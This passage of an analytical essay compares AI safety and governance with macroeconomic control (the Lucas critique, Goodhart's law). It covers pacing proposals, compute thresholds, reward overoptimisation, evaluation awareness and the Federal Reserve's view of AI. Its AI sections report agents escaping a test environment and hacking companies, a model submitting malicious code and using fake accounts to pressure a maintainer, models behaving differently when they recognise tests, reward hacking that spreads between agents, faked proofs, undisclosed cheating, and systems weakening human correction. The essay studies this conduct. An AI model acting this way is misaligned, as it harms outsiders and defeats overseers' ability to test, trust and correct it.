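Ordinary training also has a version of Lucas's problem. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of human-written text, always giving it the correct preceding words. In use, the model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, so its inputs differ from those it was trained on and small errors can build up. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare this to fitting a model to a system without feedback and then relying on it inside a feedback loop. Developers can at least run the model, collect the results and retrain on them before release.

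Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, warn against applying control theory to AI unchanged. Control theory was developed using explicit equations, whereas a neural network holds what it has learned implicitly. They argue that if the relation a network has learned can vary, the network is reliable only while conditions match its training data, but that it can be trusted more widely if a stable physical mechanism produces the relation. Economists distinguish correlations from structural relations in the same way.

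### Pacing the frontier

The proposals for governments concern the speed of the whole field. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown now. Willison (2026) summarises their worry as intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research, and SiliconANGLE reports that they believe the tools for a slowdown do not yet exist.

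A week earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training, and later that it might have to pace development. The household surveys used by government statisticians posed no such risk. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is that each company gains by continuing at full speed whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down.

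In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another leading developer, called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His legislative plan followed in November (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of the wait in place.

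A fixed wait caps how often one generation of models can help build the next. A 90-day wait allows at most four such steps a year, a 60-day wait six and a 14-day wait twenty-six. If a company needs a year to build each generation, the wait hardly matters, but if AI cuts that to a month, the wait takes up most of the cycle. The cap doesn't require anyone to forecast how fast AI will improve, so it resembles Friedman's constant money growth more than fine-tuning.

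The proposal needs a definition of "much stronger". A company could release several models that each fall just short of the definition, much as British banks moved their business out of reach of the corset. Congress or a regulator also has to enforce the wait when a company has already paid for the model and believes a competitor is close behind. At that point it would face the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, to waive the rule.

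Legislation adds its own delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Johnson's surcharge took seventeen months to get through Congress, long enough for five 90-day waits. Governments can act faster with blunter instruments. Amo Alonso and Pavone mention that the US Department of Commerce ordered a major AI laboratory to disable two flagship models in June 2026, after evidence that users might be able to get round their safeguards.

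### The charge of regulatory capture

Major developers backed Amodei's September call, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found policymakers divided. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the November plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic's support for regulation brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit themselves.

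David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks developers are responsible for safety and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, not a system of approvals, to discipline companies. Liability is also a feedback loop. No official has to predict which models are dangerous, but the correction comes only after someone has suffered harm and won a case, so liability is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm. Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026).

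Supporters of regulation can also be suspicious of who writes the rules. Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*).

The strength of the charge against the waiting period depends on what "much stronger" means. If it means stronger than anything on the market, the wait mainly binds the leaders, including Anthropic. If it means stronger than the company's own last model, the wait also slows competitors who are trying to catch up. Under either definition, risk assessments and outside evaluators burden a small company more than a large one, so the charge has more force against rules that cover smaller companies.

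### Thresholds in training compute

Several laws set the threshold for regulating an AI model by the number of floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

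On 17 October 2026 Sacks attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would class models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

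His prediction is plausible if the line never moves. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more companies could afford it. A fixed line would also miss models as methods improve. If the same ability takes a tenth of the computing, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations needs 5 × 10²⁴ and falls below the line, even though nobody has tried to evade the law.

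Training compute is still an attractive measure because companies know it before they release a model and it is much harder to fake than a test score. But it is a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two shifts as methods improve, just as the velocity of money shifted when banks invented new accounts. A compute threshold that legislators can change only every few years will be wrong for much of the time in between.

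When legislators set a threshold or a waiting period, they also have to guess how fast AI will improve. If their guesses are always wrong in the same direction, the errors add up, as the Council of Economic Advisers' overestimates of potential output did in the 1970s. A regulator who repeatedly underestimated AI progress would set safeguards for weaker models than the ones companies were building. This is a reason to prefer rules that work without an accurate forecast or that include a revision date.

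### An economy and an AI system compared

The comparison with the 1970s depends on whether the thing being steered is a model or the companies that make models.

| | National economy | AI model | AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and rerunning | Impossible | Easy for its developer | Impossible |
| Holding it still | Impossible | Possible, by fixing the weights | Impossible |
| Looking inside | Surveys and accounts, revised for years | Every number visible to the developer, though hard to interpret | Partial, since companies keep secrets |
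| Trying a policy first | Only in small experiments or simulations | Possible on copies | Rarely possible |
| Who responds to the policy | Workers, firms, banks, lenders | Nobody while the weights are fixed, the model itself during training | Developers, users, competitors |

The analogy is weak for a model with fixed weights. Economists have only one American disinflation to study, and Hazell and colleagues had to compare states to separate the effects of expectations from those of unemployment. Nguyen and colleagues ran each of their toxicity tests ten times and tried many combinations of gains on the same network. A developer can run identical copies under two policies and directly compare their behaviour, which Lucas's critics and defenders could never do with an economy. The developer can also switch the controller off in one copy, which easily solves Phillips's problem that successful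 control hides the relation being controlled.

But tests on copies are useful only to the extent that they resemble real use. Ullrich and colleagues' warning about changed conditions applies here, and a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. No one can copy the people around the model either, so a company may find a steering method that works in the laboratory and then learn that users have a way round it, or that a competitor gains customers by leaving it out.

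The analogy is stronger for systems that change themselves. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, accept that control makes sense for a fixed agent but argue that it fails for one that can alter how it learns. They imagine a system that learns both from success at its task and from human correction. Since correction sometimes interferes with the task, the system may edit itself to give correction less weight, even if it isn't hostile. If each edit cuts that weight by a tenth, then after twenty edits the same correction has about an eighth of its original effect, although the system may still pass every familiar test.

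This goes further than the Lucas critique. Households changed their forecasts when policy changed, but a tax still took money from them. Wang and colleagues describe a system on which the instrument gradually stops working. Their evidence is a theoretical argument and a small artificial experiment, and they do not claim to have observed the problem in deployed systems.

A milder version arises whenever one model helps to build the next, which is the situation Amodei's waiting period addresses. Tests on today's model are then less informative about its successor, because the model and its developers have changed the system being tested. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this directly by measuring how far a fixed batch of corrections still moves the system after each change. Developers could run that check on a copy before the change takes effect.

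## Experiments on AI systems: do measures hold up when they become targets

Developers judge AI systems by measures such as test scores and predicted ratings, and acting on a measure can change what it means. Economists encountered two forms of this problem. Goodhart's law describes how pressure on a measure breaks its link with the goal, and the Lucas critique describes how people behave differently because the policy has changed. AI experiments have produced examples of both, and researchers can tell them apart more easily than they could in an economy because they can copy a model and change one condition at a time.

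### Optimising against a reward model

Developers who train a language model on human feedback optimise it against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. To find out how far they can safely optimise, they would need many human ratings of the answers, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against them and scored the results with the large one.

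The true reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the usual training method, they fitted the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d* · (*α* − *β* · log *d*)

where *R* is the gain in true reward and *d* is how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. More exactly, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's probabilities for its answers before and after training. *α* sets the size of the early gains and *β* how quickly they erode. The curve doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where it would have an infinite slope.

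Suppose *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, and the small reward model's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance. The constant rate is based on the experiments, where that score kept climbing, in the end roughly in proportion to *d*.

| Distance *d* | Score from the small reward model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
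| 8 | 9.6 | −0.32 |

The true reward peaks where log *d* equals *α*/*β* − 1. By a distance of 8, the answers are worse than before training, although the score developers can see is higher than ever. The best stopping point is also sensitive to *β*. A developer who thinks *β* is 0.4 stops at a distance of 4.5 and loses almost a fifth of the possible gain. One who thinks it is 0.3 continues to 10.3, where the true reward is −1.7.

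Larger reward models did better, and so did those trained on more comparisons, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. A language model five times larger did not over-optimise sooner. Penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early.

Part of the shortfall is ordinary luck. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the share of a high score that reflects true quality is

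Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Lucas's sellers use the same formula to decide how much of a price rise is specific to their own market. If quality and noise vary equally, the best-scoring of ten answers scores about 2.2 above average but is only about 1.1 better than average. Noise of this kind makes gains smaller than expected but never turns them into losses. Since Gao and colleagues saw losses, either the noise was of a different kind or optimisation had reached answers that the reward model could no longer judge reliably.

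They also tried a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The gain then follows *d*(*α* − *βd*). They chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model cannot have adapted. Selection alone made the measure diverge from the goal, so this is a case of Goodhart's law but not of the Lucas critique.

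Later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation in these experiments and may have made it worse.

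### Looking for the breaking point in advance

Researchers could see the peak in the experiments because they had defined the true reward themselves, but a company training a model for the public has no such reference. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers therefore cannot know beforehand where improvement will turn into harm. Training never fully achieves its stated objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and the optimisation stops short of the best solution. The objective also only approximates what the developer wants. Mathematical work on Goodhart's law shows that some gaps between a proxy and a goal only slow progress under strong optimisation, while others make the outcome worse without limit. Developers cannot tell which kind they have unless they can describe the gap mathematically. Maier and colleagues conclude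 that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

If nobody can find the breaking point, though, the limit can't be set just short of it. It would have to be a cautious number chosen without a forecast, like Friedman's constant rate of money growth. Maier and colleagues also predict that optimisation past the limit ends in loss of control. This prediction assumes that capable systems tend to resist correction whatever their goals are, which some researchers dispute.

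Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a partial answer to the question of where to stop. They treat training as choosing among answers whose true quality varies at random, with the help of a limited number of comparisons, and prove that

gain ≤ *σ* · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the divergence, the square of Gao's *d*. *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* the share of possible answers relevant to a given request, and *σ* the spread of true quality. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so *K* should grow in step with log(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

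With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at one in a thousand, the second term is about 6.4, and moving the model further than that cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as much data raises the term to 8.7, which allows a gain only 17 per cent larger. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its verdicts. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in true reward, and it still held when they added noise to the judge's preferences.

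Their result covers errors that come from having too little data. In both their experiments and Gao's, the judge's score is the goal by definition, so the objective cannot be wrong. Real raters may prefer confident or flattering answers, and then training on more comparisons makes the reward model match that preference more closely. Maier and colleagues' argument still applies to that kind of error.

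The Lucas critique would also matter for another possible error, in which a widely used model changes what people want, as a recommendation system changes what its users watch. The target then moves in response to the steering. Maier and colleagues set this aside because research on it is too preliminary.

### Training on the test

A measure can also fail because developers train on examples that closely resemble it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models, using a test made of fictional dilemmas in which the model can misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, a different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about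 the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

After the model was trained on cases similar to those in the test, its score no longer indicated good conduct in general. Similarly, the money measures that governments targeted came to behave differently from those they did not target. Both are examples of Goodhart's law. Nothing suggests that the model knew which cases would count toward the score; it had learned what to do in one kind of situation.

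The separate audits were informative because nobody had trained on them. They can become less informative even if developers never put them in the training data. If developers try ten training methods and keep the one with the best audit result, they are running best-of-ten on the audit. By the calculation above, if quality and noise vary equally, half of the winner's lead is luck. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists the general risk of "contamination or 'Goodharting'" among the things to check about training.

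Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A flawed reward can therefore change behavior that nobody was measuring, as well as waste effort on the wrong target. Researchers similarly worry that a model trained on monitors' verdicts could learn to hide misconduct instead of stopping it.

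### Recognising the test

The closest AI parallel to the Lucas critique involves models that can tell when someone is testing them. Much of the evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The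 institute says this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at the institute with simulated tools. When a long task outgrows a model's working memory, the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to sixteen pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all sixteen. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who relied on interviews would have passed this model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better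 to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

They then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Anthropic model | Runs with an attempt (%) | OpenAI model | Runs with an attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 32 |
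| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | | |

The last three Anthropic models are newer than Mythos 5, so the left-hand side looks like rapid progress. But in the reasoning they write out before acting, the newer models also suggested much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment, that is, of whether they would respect the limits of their task. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of the runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the fall. In a September study of separate incidents, Anthropic had found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 in a replay, though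 still at rates it called concerning.

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks at a rate *a* when it does not. If it recognises a share *s* of the tests, its measured attack rate is (1 − *s*)·*a*, which understates *a*. The measured rate is 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 60 per cent for Mythos 5. For Opus 5 to be as dangerous as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise more than 98 per cent of the tests. If it recognised 80 per cent, it would attack in 5 per cent of the others, still a large improvement on 60 per cent.

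This calculation favours Anthropic's reading, but it assumes that recognition happens at random. A model may become suspicious exactly when a scenario offers an easy chance to attack, in which case the runs without suspicion are those with little temptation. The suspicion a model writes down also understates how often it recognises a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45 per cent of cases, though it had mentioned this unprompted in only 2 per cent.

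Recognising a test can also bias results the other way. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Its figure of 32 per cent is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke its instructions. A model's claim that its targets are simulated does not excuse an attack either, since Mythos 5 had said the same about the real maintainer in July. It often gave poor reasons for this claim, such as that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to an AI.

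Sargent's proof about economies under a single policy rule has a parallel in AI testing. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only under test produce identical test results, so more testing of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Evaluators need evidence from conditions the model believes are real, or a way to change whether it believes it is being tested while keeping everything else the same.

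Researchers have started to measure directly whether models recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could tell the institute's tests from real use when prompted. Unprompted awareness was slightly lower in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, so it need not rise with every model. Anthropic also looks for recognition in a model's internal activity. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent.

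The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without one, readers cannot correct the audit results. The criticism is fair, and the post usefully distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. If a model is invariant, the evidence is sound even if the model recognises every test. Similarly, under the Lucas critique, old estimates still hold when people know which regime they are in, provided their decisions do not depend on it. Developers could check for invariance by using activation steering to suppress the signs of recognition in a copy of the model, then comparing its behaviour with the original's. However, the steering might change other things as well, which would make the comparison less reliable.

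### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models also game the measures of success they are given during a task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested cheated on cyber tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Many companies now run large teams of agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, and one agent's trick can spread to the rest of the team.

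*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem, and one of the tests used to check its code was faulty. Agents could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

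Vaid found that the gap came from one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. Changing only the announced rule changed behaviour at once, as Lucas would have expected of households that heard about a new tax. The instructions still prohibited cheating, so the agents were responding to what the system would reward rather than what it allowed.

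Copying greatly increased cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Seeing a cheat rejected did little to deter agents, though it should have if they were only working out what the checker accepts. So the Lucas critique explains the effect of the announcement better than it explains the spread of cheating between agents, which looks more like imitation. Imitation is the harder problem for someone designing a control system, because a clear and well-enforced rule would not be enough to stop it.

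A similar spread happened without anyone designing it. About 100 Google DeepMind agents were proving mathematical statements. A program checked each proof, and a shared library automatically stored every accepted one. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that after 37 genuine solutions, one agent found it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make an unproved claim trivially true. Other agents found the fake proofs while browsing the library for good technique. According to tbreak, a technology site, agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

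The checker's verdict was a good measure of a valid proof until agents started searching for gaps in the checker, so the original trick is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. One failure then led to dozens because work that passed the checker was still recorded in the library as good after the verdict had stopped being reliable.

The DeepMind case cannot show how much of the cheating was copied, because agents that would have cheated anyway may have looked for examples. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the same doubt about the OpenAI agents that broke out of their testing environment in July. Those agents shared exploits on a message board that agents were unlikely to find unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided what each agent saw, but they used a programming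 exercise with a single faulty test, which is a much simpler setting than the OpenAI agents' environment.

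## Economies in which AI systems act: observation and simulation

The Federal Reserve cannot rerun the American economy with AI removed to see what changes, the way Vaid could rerun a team of AI agents with one line of its instructions removed. It has to set interest rates while companies spend heavily on data centres and investors expect AI to make workers much more productive, and judge how much of that gain has already happened. Some researchers also want to use AI to help steer the economy, by testing policies on simulated people before a government applies them to real ones.

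### The case for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, argued that AI could raise potential output and so allow lower interest rates. If AI lets each worker produce more, the economy can meet more spending without straining its capacity, and each item costs less to make, so inflation eases. Warsh (2026), in *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*, told senators in April that "America's economic growth potential is rising". Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warned in May that Warsh had based much of his case for rate cuts on a predicted productivity boom and might cut too early.

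Warsh was more cautious in his 28 August speech at the Jackson Hole conference, *In Our Time* (Warsh 2026). He called AI "a new variable" and asked whether and when it would bring a large, lasting rise in productivity. He said the Federal Reserve can observe activity but can only infer what is happening to supply. He declined to rely on a formula such as the Taylor rule, because economists do not understand the economy precisely enough. Inflation was 3.7 per cent on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and he said prices should be its main concern.

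On 16 November, Fed Chairman Warsh opened a conference on AI in San Francisco. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he spoke of growth well above its long-run average, but spent more time than before on the risks, including job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint. He did not mention inflation. *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he wants policymakers to prepare for AI without trying to speed up or slow down its adoption.

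Warsh has appointed a task force on productivity and jobs to advise the Federal Reserve. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, ethansharris thinks Warsh still accepts the logic of rate cuts, though he no longer argues for them openly, and has staffed the task force with people who share that view. One of its leaders, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, fits this description poorly. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, quotes him telling the November conference that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed". He expects regulation to keep AI from changing health care, education and housing quickly, so productivity growth across the economy may barely increase.

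For example, if industries that make up 15 per cent of the economy raise productivity by 10 per cent a year and the rest manage 1 per cent, average productivity growth is 2.35 per cent. If the fast industries' prices fall so far that their share of spending drops to 10 per cent, the average falls to 1.9 per cent. So the executives at the conference, including one who said AI had made his engineers five times as productive, could be right about their own companies and Andreessen could still be right about the economy.

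### Demand now, supply later

Many of Warsh's colleagues think AI is currently raising inflation. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, said on 19 November that building AI infrastructure was pushing up demand and prices, and that any easing of inflation through productivity would come only "in the future" (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Data centres compete with other buyers for chips, electricity and copper, which makes consumer electronics more expensive. Rugaber reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

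Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* finds the same order of events in the national accounts. AI-related investment added about one percentage point to growth by early 2026, nearly as much as in the 1999 technology boom. Output per hour has also grown faster since 2023, but this acceleration began before the investment boom, so the new data centres cannot have caused it.

Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares AI to news of a future gain. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem 2026), he argues that people who expect to be richer borrow and spend before the extra goods exist. A central bank that tolerates the resulting inflation is betting that the goods will arrive and the public will stay patient. He would rather resist inflation now and cut rates later if the gains appear.

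Even a real productivity boom may not lower inflation much if everyone expects it. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, simulated a lasting rise in productivity growth in a model used by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which he heads. When households and firms recognised the change only gradually, inflation stayed lower for a long time. When they recognised it at once, inflation fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and real interest rates had to rise immediately. Investors already expect a boom, so the case for lower rates is weaker than it would be if AI's gains were a surprise. As in Lucas's example of the temporary tax, the effect depends on what people expect.

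Supporters of patience point to the 1990s. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, recalls in *The AI Moment* (Daly 2026) that Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, distrusted official figures showing little gain from computers. He relied on what companies told him and argued against raising rates, and later data showed that productivity growth had sped up. Musalem replies that Greenspan's committee did not cut rates for this reason. It kept the overnight rate above 5 per cent, more than 3 points above inflation. In November 2026 the rate was between 3.75 and 4 per cent, roughly equal to the inflation rate Warsh had cited in August. Greenspan's example therefore supports holding rates steady at a high level more than cutting them.

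### What a one-point error would do

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Daly said in February that most studies of whole economies had found little effect so far. Musalem's staff put the probability that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth at 25 per cent in early 2026. Williams reports that productivity has grown by about 3 per cent a year in good periods since the war and about 1.5 per cent in others. With a 25 per cent chance of the higher rate, expected growth is about 1.9 per cent a year.

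For the longer run, Money and Banking uses a survey of economists by Karger and colleagues. The typical respondent expected annual productivity growth by 2050 of 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, 3 per cent if it is moderate and 4 per cent if it is rapid. Some expected economic growth of more than 10 per cent a year if progress is rapid. Respondents gave rapid progress a probability of only 14 per cent, but they answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Disagreement about what a given AI capability would do to the economy explained about 16 per cent of the differences between their growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how capable AI will become explained almost none.

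Neighbouring scenarios in the survey differ by one percentage point in annual growth. Suppose a central bank wrongly believes that AI has raised the growth of potential output from 2 to 3 per cent. Output keeps growing at 2 per cent, so the bank sees slack that does not exist and, following Taylor's rule, lowers its interest rate by half a point for each point of slack. In the textbook model that Musalem describes, faster expected growth also raises the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. The last column assumes that the bank raises its estimate of that rate by one point.

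| Years after the mistake | Slack the bank wrongly sees (% of output) | Error in the interest rate from the gap alone (points) | Error if the bank also raises its normal real rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

A bank that believes in the boom and follows the theory consistently would at first set rates too high. Rugaber reports that Jefferson made a related point in November, saying that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation fell. The argument for lower rates includes only AI's effect on the gap.

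By Orphanides's formula, a central bank that follows Taylor's rule adds one point to inflation for each point by which it persistently overestimates slack. The formula can overstate the effect. Money and Banking reports that the Federal Reserve's real-time figures overstated slack by an average of 1.5 points from 2002 to 2014, yet consumer prices rose by only a little over 2 per cent a year. Firmly anchored inflation expectations probably helped, and the overnight rate was stuck near zero from the end of 2008, so the Fed could not have followed the rule after that.

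Taylor's rule also shows how much unseen spare capacity would justify today's interest rate of 3.9 per cent. With inflation at 3.7 per cent and no output gap, the rule prescribes 6.55 per cent. For it to prescribe 3.9 per cent, output would have to be more than 5 per cent below potential. Some of the inflation comes from tariffs and oil, but even with underlying inflation of 3 per cent, output would have to be more than 3 per cent below potential. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in August, and Warsh himself called the labour market consistent with full employment. For the rate to be justified, then, AI must have created a great deal of spare capacity without putting many people out of work.

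Money and Banking compares first estimates of the output gap with current ones over 111 quarters since 1993. The average revision was 1.2 points, and in 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign. It suggests that central banks rely less on the gap and follow a rule that changes the interest rate in response to inflation and output growth. In a simple version, the bank raises its rate by half a point for each point of inflation above 2 per cent, and lowers it by half a point for each point by which growth falls short of its estimated trend. A mistake about the level of potential output has no effect under this rule. If the bank overestimates trend growth by one point, inflation settles at 3 per cent, where the increase for high inflation cancels the cut for apparently low growth. Under Taylor's rule, the same mistake would add a further point to long-run inflation for every year it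 lasted.

### Rising costs and fragile finance

Mistakes about potential output are not the only way AI could mislead a central bank. In *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu 2026), inflation depends directly on firms' costs:

*π* = *κy* + *λ*·(*w* + *τ* − *a*) + *βπe*

*y* is the output gap, *w* is the real price of labour and other inputs, and *τ* is the effect of frictions in the markets for those inputs. *a* is the productivity firms actually achieve, and *πe* is expected future inflation. All variables except inflation and expected inflation are deviations from their normal levels. *λ* measures how strongly costs feed into prices, *β* is a little below 1, and *κ* is *λ* multiplied by the rate at which costs rise with output.

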